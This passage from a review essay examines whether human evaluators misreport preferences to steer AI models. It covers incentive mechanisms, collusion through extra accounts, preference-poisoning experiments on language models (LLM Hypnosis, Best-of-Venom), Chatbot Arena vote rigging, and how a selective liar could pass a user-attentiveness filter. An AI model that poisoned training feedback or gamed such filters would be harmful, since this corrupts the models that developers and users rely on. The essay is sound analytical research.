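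The 2026 version proves that the median can be inaccurate even if everyone is honest. If one evaluator is always exactly right and the median report has a squared error of at least 1/2 in every round, the median's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Hao and Duan also list the median among the untruthful methods in their conclusion, but this proof doesn't show that it is untruthful.

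The 2024 experiments used Reddit post summaries and evaluators with randomly generated preferences. With 100 evaluators and 50 pairs per round, regret per round fell towards zero under the new rule but not under the average or the median. In the 2026 simulations, the most accurate of five evaluators had over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. When the developer could consult only one evaluator per round, the most accurate one had nearly an 80% chance of being chosen after 2,500 rounds.

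Hao and Duan also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify a radio channel as busy or idle. They ran 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples. Their rule did best of the six methods they compared, judged by how often the tuned model was right where the original was wrong. That measure ignores the questions the original got right and the tuned model got wrong. The evaluators' beliefs came from radio measurements, so the experiment provides little evidence of how people would behave.

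The theorem is about an evaluator's own weight, but evaluators presumably want influence, which depends on their share of the total. Suppose *α* is 0.1 and everyone else is certain that a response is better. If they are wrong, they all lose weight, and any weight that a dissenter keeps becomes a larger share. An evaluator with little weight who thinks the response has a 50% chance of being better would maximise their expected share in the next round by reporting about 47%. This distortion is small, but the problem is worse in the last round. Evaluators then have no later weight to protect, so one who has built up 90% of the weight and cares about the final model can report anything.

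Weighting by accuracy also requires a correct answer that comes to light later. In the 2026 version, road sensors or radio records supply it, and Hao and Duan say that such checks aren't available for ordinary crowdsourcing. They allow for errors in the check, and if it is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the best lie differs from the truth by at most *ε*. But no later event will settle how a model ought to discuss abortion. If the developer used the majority's preference as the correct answer, it would reward evaluators for predicting the majority, and anyone who honestly reported a minority view would lose influence.

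### Paying for answers that nobody can check

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes two well-known methods that economists have for such cases. Peer prediction pays an evaluator according to how well their report predicts another evaluator's report. Under Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and guess how others will answer, and they earn a reward when their answer is more common than people guessed. People who hold a view tend to think it more common than other people do. If you hold a view, you should therefore expect others to underestimate how common it is, so your honest answer has the highest expected reward.

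Both methods assume that evaluators care only about the payment. In a peer-prediction example from *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025), an evaluator can expect to earn 0.54 by being honest, 0 by being lazy and −0.74 by lying. Lying therefore earns 1.28 less than honesty, but an evaluator will still lie if the resulting change to the model is worth more than that to them.

The developer can respond by increasing the payments. Multiplying them all by ten raises the cost of lying to 12.8. This works if the developer knows roughly how much evaluators care about influencing the model, and it might not cost much in a large pool, because one person's answers barely change the model. But a company with a product to promote could have much more at stake than a typical evaluator.

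A harder problem is that honesty is only an equilibrium here, meaning that it is an evaluator's best choice if the other evaluator is honest too. Evaluators who want the same false result can agree to report it. Their reports will then match, and they may get both the payment and the model they want.

### Wages, surpluses and extra accounts

Park and colleagues suggest two ways to charge evaluators, who normally expect a developer to pay them. A government agency could impose the cost through taxes, or AI companies could adjust what they pay each evaluator. The second option fits Sun and colleagues' result that adding an amount unrelated to a group's own report doesn't affect its incentives. A developer could pay a fixed wage and deduct the charge from it, but the wage would have to be larger than the largest possible charge, or some evaluators would end up owing money for their work.

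Another objection is that the budget may not balance. VCG charges leave a surplus, such as the 0.25 that Ben pays, and returning it to the evaluators can give them a reason to misreport. Suppose Ana receives whatever Ben pays. If she reports that *b* is worth 0.99 to her instead of 0.75, the rule still picks *a*, whose total is 1, but Ben's payment to her rises from 0.25 to 0.49. The developer can avoid this by keeping the surplus, though that is harder to justify to volunteers than to advertisers.

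Collusion is more damaging. Suppose Ana opens a second account, and both accounts report that *a* is worth nothing and *b* is worth 3/4. Output *b* now wins by 3/2 to 1/2. If either account were removed, the other would still outbid Ben, so neither changes the result and neither pays anything. Two people who both want *b* could do the same, and they could claim any value they liked, since neither would have to pay it. Sun and colleagues' rule deters a group from overstating its size but not from posing as two groups. The median rule doesn't prevent manipulation through extra accounts either, because each one adds another report.

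A developer can check the identities of evaluators it hires, but this is much harder with anonymous users, and weighting by accuracy doesn't solve the problem. In Hao and Duan's method, everyone starts with a weight of 1, and weights only go down. If new accounts also start at 1, an evaluator with a bad record can regain full weight by opening a new account. The 2026 version considers newcomers who start with less weight than an established evaluator, and shows that a more accurate newcomer eventually overtakes the established one. If *α* is 0.1, and the newcomer starts with a tenth of the established evaluator's weight and has an average squared error that is lower by 0.1, the bound on the time this takes is 231 rounds, or more than four years of weekly rounds.

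## What has been observed in people and in live feedback systems

The theorems describe what evaluators could gain by lying, but not how far a few false reports can change a real model or whether the people who rate AI outputs lie to steer it. Experiments suggest that a few false reports can matter, at least under some conditions. There is much less evidence that evaluators make such reports.

### How far a few false reports can go

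Developers often collect ratings from ordinary users as well as hired evaluators. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied what a malicious user could achieve just by sending prompts and rating the model's replies thumbs up or thumbs down. They simulated a user who rewarded false or harmful replies, mixed these ratings with ordinary feedback from a public dataset, and trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on the mixture. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were malicious.

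| What the user promoted | Chosen in a two-option test | Given in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up animal | 65%, up from 5% | No effect at this scale |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No effect at this scale |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The model's scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would not have noticed anything wrong.

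A large pool of ordinary ratings did little to dilute a much smaller number of malicious ones in an experiment by Hillel and colleagues. When they mixed 100 malicious examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. They suggest this happened because the malicious ratings all pushed the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ratings were mostly about other things. If nobody else rates answers about an obscure subject, a single user provides all the feedback on it.

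The open-ended results are much less alarming, except for the code. For the made-up animal and the financial news, the model went back to its original answers even with 5,000 examples, 40% of them malicious. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them malicious, it gave false answers 16% of the time. It did so 93% of the time when the researchers wrote false examples directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do.

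The effect also depended on the training method. The main experiments used a method designed for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model, Hillel and colleagues report only 11% in the two-option test and 5% in open-ended answers. They call this comparable to their main result, which seems like an overstatement. Since they simulated all the feedback on small open models, the experiments don't show how well the attack would work against a commercial developer that screens its data.

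Earlier work assumed a more powerful attacker. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added false comparisons to two public datasets to try to make a model speak well or badly of a target such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees. They added 3,500 comparisons to a dataset of 349,000 (about 1%) and 2,000 to one of 44,000 (about 5%). With the smaller dataset, the share of cases in which the reward model scored the attacker's output above the one people had originally preferred rose from 22% to 88%. With the larger one, it rose from 65% to 90%, a smaller change because the reward model already tended to favour such outputs.

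In most of the experiments, one round of further training was enough to double how often the model made the mentions the attacker wanted. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72%, and Baumgärtner and colleagues found the false comparisons hard to detect. Using separate data for the reward model and the language model weakened the attack. The attacker in these experiments also supplied the outputs being compared, whereas an evaluator normally only chooses between outputs that someone else has provided.

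Later research has studied attackers who can only reverse existing judgments, which is closer to an evaluator's position. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) explains that this is harder than adding new data because the attacker is limited to the comparisons already in the dataset. It also gives mathematical certificates that, for some datasets, no attack that reverses a given number of judgments can succeed. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses the minimum cost of such an attack and reports that existing defences offer limited protection.

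However, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds data may need a large amount of it. A few percent is therefore not always enough, and the amount needed depends on the dataset, the training method and the attacker's goal. Evaluators are also weaker than most of these simulated attackers, because they can falsify only their own judgments, whereas most of the attackers can choose which judgments to reverse from the whole dataset.

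Public leaderboards raise the same problem. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare replies from two models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models from these votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated manipulation using about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. Adding hundreds of new votes, well under 0.1% of the total, could improve a model's rank. A developer would have an obvious commercial motive to do this. The study shows that the leaderboard was vulnerable, but because the researchers cast the new votes themselves, it isn't evidence that anyone had exploited it.

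### People who know they are training an AI

No published study seems to have tested whether people who rate a language model's outputs misreport their views to steer it. This is hard to test well because researchers have to know what the evaluators really think. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) questions the assumption that evaluators always have a preference for the rating task to capture. Someone with no settled view may answer differently on different days without lying. A convincing test would therefore randomly tell some evaluators, but not others, that their ratings will train a model they care about, and compare the two groups' ratings of the same outputs.

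The closest experiments use this design with a bargaining game instead of ratings. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, recruited 217 people to respond to 24 proposed splits of $10. The researchers told roughly half of the participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the control group did.

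A second experiment, with 339 recruits, added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would face. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and about as many as people training an AI they would face themselves. These participants gave up money and couldn't expect to earn it back from the AI they trained, so their motive seems to have been to make the AI fairer.

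Participants didn't give up much money by rejecting offers, though. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. The training groups saw a picture of a webcam as a reminder that an AI was learning from them, and the control group did not, so some of the difference between the groups might come from feeling watched.

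*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same pattern in a larger series of five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to the WashU press release *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who had trained an AI kept up their changed behaviour in a later session, even after being told that their choices would no longer train anything. A purely strategic person would have stopped, because rejecting offers now had a cost and no effect on an AI.

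Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, then set up a conflict between fairness and profit. This time the AI would learn how to respond to later proposals from the participants or others. Someone who wanted to earn as much as possible should have accepted unfair offers, both to collect the money and to teach the AI to accept them. Across three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers instead. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on calculation when training AI. But someone who calculated carefully and valued fairness more than a few cents could have made the same choices.

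These experiments show that people will change their behaviour to influence an AI. They are weaker evidence of misreporting, because rejecting a $3 offer may be an honest way of saying that $3 is too little. An evaluator who compares two outputs can express such a view by answering truthfully. The usual reason to exaggerate is to offset other evaluators who favour a different result, and the participants had no information about any such people.

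Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, varied how much of an algorithm's training data came from other people. Each of the 127 participants made 30 choices about splitting money with a partner. The algorithm learned from these choices and then made a 31st choice, which determined half of the participants' total pay. Some participants supplied all of the training data, while others supplied 1% and 99 earlier participants supplied the rest.

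People who supplied 1% of an algorithm's training data chose more selfishly than people who supplied all of it. Their choices also had less effect on their own later pay, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. In another group, each person was the only trainer of an algorithm that decided for strangers, and this group behaved much like people who trained an algorithm for themselves. Klockmann and colleagues think people felt less responsible when their data was a small part of the total. If the same is true of evaluators, someone in a pool of thousands may try less hard to steer a model than someone who trains it alone.

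The experiment also provides a hint about whether people exaggerate their feedback. A participant who wanted a generous algorithm and expected the other trainers to be selfish could have tried to compensate by being extra generous. But when participants shared the training with one other person, or trained an algorithm for strangers, those who expected others to be selfish were more selfish themselves. This is only a correlation, and selfish people may assume that everyone else is like them. Still, it is the opposite of what one would expect if most people were trying to pull the result back towards a fair split.

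*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (2022) reports a companion experiment by the same researchers, with 161 people making the choices. All of them knew their choices would train an algorithm, and some were told it would be used for a future pair. That information alone didn't change their behaviour. They became more generous when their own later payment also depended on the algorithm and might be swapped with their partner's. These results don't contradict Treiman and colleagues' finding that people will pay to make an AI fair to strangers. Since everyone in the companion experiment knew about the training, it can't show what effect that knowledge had.

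### Users, crowd workers and a chatbot

People seem to steer recommendation systems. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and Allen (2024) built a music player and gave participants different incentives and different information about how its algorithm learned. Participants changed their behaviour to influence later recommendations, and the researchers' analysis ruled out a wish to please the experimenters as the main reason. From the experiment and a survey, they concluded that such behaviour is common.

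Here, users misreport to steer their own recommendations. Someone who skips a song they like, because they don't want more of the same, gives a misleading signal about that song to get a better playlist, and they don't have to outvote anyone to do it. An evaluator of a shared model has less incentive to misreport, because they get only a small part of the benefit and may not notice any effect.

Among crowd workers, the best-documented motive for misreporting is money. Hao and Duan cite studies in which a substantial number of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, misreported their demographics, experience or devices to qualify for better-paid tasks. These workers lied about themselves rather than about the quality of an AI's output, but such lies could still distort a model. If a developer recruits evaluators from a particular group so that the group can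 influence the model, people who falsely claim to belong to it will reduce that influence.

Hao and Duan's example of lying for influence is the "wet bias", the tendency of some weather forecasters to exaggerate the chance of rain. They interpret it as an attempt to gain more weight in a platform's combined forecast. A simpler possible explanation is that people complain more about unexpected rain than about unexpected sunshine.

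The clearest case of people steering a live AI system is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 that learned from its conversations on Twitter. As Treiman and colleagues recount, users deliberately taught it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic, and it was offline within 16 hours. But nobody had asked these users to judge Tay's outputs, and they look more like saboteurs than like evaluators who wanted a model that suited them better.

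### Would a quality filter catch a careful liar?

ChatGPT sometimes shows users two replies and asks which they prefer. A developer can't easily check these choices, because users write their own prompts and have no obligation to take the question seriously. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two replies with different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's reply more often than users who click at random.

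Suppose attentive users prefer the stronger model's reply a fraction *μ* of the time. Cai and Li assume that a given user picks it with probability

1/2 + *η* · (*μ* − 1/2),

where *η* is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. The method estimates *η* from the user's record of choices and discards the data from users who seem careless. It doesn't look at the prompts or the replies.

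Cai and Li tested the filter on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, using an existing reward model to stand in for a fully attentive person. Keeping the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by 1 to 6 percentage points in their main tests. When both replies came from the same model, the win rate was 59% with or without the filter, compared with 67% when the researchers used each user's true attentiveness.

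None of the simulated users lied, but the formula can be used to work out what would happen if one did. At *μ* = 0.74, the value for one of the pairs of models that Cai and Li used, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a random clicker in about 25. Suppose a user is honest except on one political subject, which comes up in five of the 50 comparisons. Even if all five lies favour the weaker model, this user still picks the stronger one about 33 times. An honest user's total typically varies by about three by chance, so the liar's total would look only slightly low for an honest user, and the liar would usually pass.

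The filter would catch someone who reversed every answer, because that person would pick the stronger model only about 13 times. It could also remove an honest user who prefers the weaker model's replies, perhaps because they are shorter. Cai and Li's main analysis assumes that *μ* is the same for everyone, though they suggest grouping users where it isn't. They also say developers could reward attentive feedback with credits or badges. If the rewards depended on this measure, users who honestly preferred the weaker model would have a new reason to misreport their preferences.
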